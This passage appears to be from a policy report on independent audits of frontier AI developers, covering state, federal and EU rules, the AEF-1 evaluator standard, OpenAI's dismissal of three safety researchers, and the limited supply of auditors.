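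| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Competent, financially independent auditors | 2028, then every year | Catastrophic risks | A legal duty to be audited |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory outside audit | – | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Legal duties to disclose |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Qualified independent evaluators, if the company can find them | EU duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Systemic risks, including after release | Following the code gives a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act |
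| White House Accord | Companies that signed | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | Signed 29 September 2026 | Safety practices | None in law |

California will designate qualified auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Illinois requires audits, but no body there is named to decide who is qualified to do them. A company covered by the Illinois requirement could choose an auditor that California has designated, though it doesn't have to.

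The meaning of "financially independent" in the Illinois law also matters. If it rules out fees from the company being audited, someone else has to pay for the audits. If it allows ordinary fees, companies may still be able to choose a lenient auditor.

The EU code makes an exception for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. This is understandable in a small market, but a company could benefit from not looking very hard. Brundage and colleagues note that signing is voluntary, and that Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed as of January.

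The White House Accord, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, is looser still. NPR says the companies also promise to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. The accord calls for an evaluator "or" an auditor, which gives the companies a lot of freedom, because an evaluator might run one test while an auditor examines the whole company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that important questions remain open, such as who will fund the evaluators and what access they will get.

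Two federal proposals would go further. One, the FRONTIER AI Act, was introduced in Congress with bipartisan support in July 2026. It would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce, which would check whether the developers were reducing catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop evaluation standards. The bill would combine mandatory assessments with licensing of the assessors, which California and Illinois have kept separate, but it had not become law at the time of writing.

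The other proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license auditors and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Auditors might then report bad news more freely, but careless ones would also have less to fear, so CAISI would have to inspect their work properly. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

Under Connecticut's pilot scheme, an approved IVO's assessment can give a company "evidentiary support" in a civil case. This may persuade more companies to seek an audit, but it also makes a favourable result more valuable, which gives companies more reason to choose a lenient auditor.

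Kalkar and colleagues criticise most of these measures for focusing on frontier models and catastrophes. Their criticism is a good argument for auditing risky applications too, but it doesn't make audits of the developers less useful.

### The AEF-1 standard

Without detailed laws, evaluators have written their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum began in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators need to be able to send the model open-ended queries and ideally to examine its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

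AEF-1 also requires that payment not depend on the findings, and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Kalkar and colleagues add that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares. This is stricter than the rule Brundage and colleagues propose for junior team members.

Readers can use these conditions as a checklist. The summer pilot at OpenAI, for example, would have had difficulty meeting the requirement to be open about publication limits, because the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. But AEF-1 covers only the conditions of an evaluation, so an evaluator with plenty of time, access and freedom could still run a bad test.

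Evaluators wrote the standard and, for now, also decide whether they have met it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should fund independent checks, including tests of whether two auditors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. On 8 October the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

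Balesni and Korbak gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning.

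Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement published by Financial Express (*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the letter described and the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. They also said they agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling wasn't limited to their work with an outside group. METR declined to comment.

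The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers can't disprove an accusation whose details they say they never received. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule while doing useful work with an auditor, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against its critics.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the assessors in the November agreements. The dismissals may have a more lasting effect on the remaining staff. Balesni says former colleagues told him they were afraid to speak. If that is true, auditors will hear fewer warnings in interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

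Companies could reduce this risk by telling employees in writing what they may share with an auditor. If a company then wants to discipline an employee over those conversations, someone outside management should review the evidence first. At OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee might be able to do this. An auditor could also ask to see the investigation in confidence, because a report that relies on staff interviews should say whether staff could speak freely.

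### Too few auditors in too few countries

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluators of frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people full time. In January they put METR at about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent funding. AI companies compete for the same people and can usually pay more.

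Basic audits of the largest developers are possible despite this shortage. If nine companies each needed two audits a year, and each audit occupied ten people for four months, the total would be 60 person-years, or a fifth of a workforce of 300. But those people also do research and investigate incidents, and continuous audits of whole companies would take far more of their time. Brundage and colleagues think broad coverage is probably achievable at the lower assurance levels, but not yet at the highest. A law that requires more audits than competent people can carry out will encourage quick, superficial ones.

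Accreditation could help new firms enter the market, but Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. They recommend proficiency tests, some of them hidden in an evaluator's routine work, and separate approval for different subjects. An auditor qualified to assess a tutoring program, for example, may know nothing about cyberattacks.

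The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum were all based in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and rules on moving data across borders can prevent foreign auditors from examining these models. If Chinese developers agreed to audits but trusted only Chinese auditors, and American developers trusted only American ones, neither government would have much reason to believe the other country's audit reports.

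Inviting more countries to take part may not be enough to change this. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models. In the African projects, teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access were at most partly independent, because someone else could stop the work.

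Concentration can also lead auditors to make the same mistakes. Many evaluators and company researchers know one another and have similar ideas about which risks matter, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could create a "monoculture". Five audits by people with the same training and assumptions may provide far less evidence than five independent audits. An auditor from another country or profession, given the access and money to run the tests, might find problems that another specialist from the same circle would miss.
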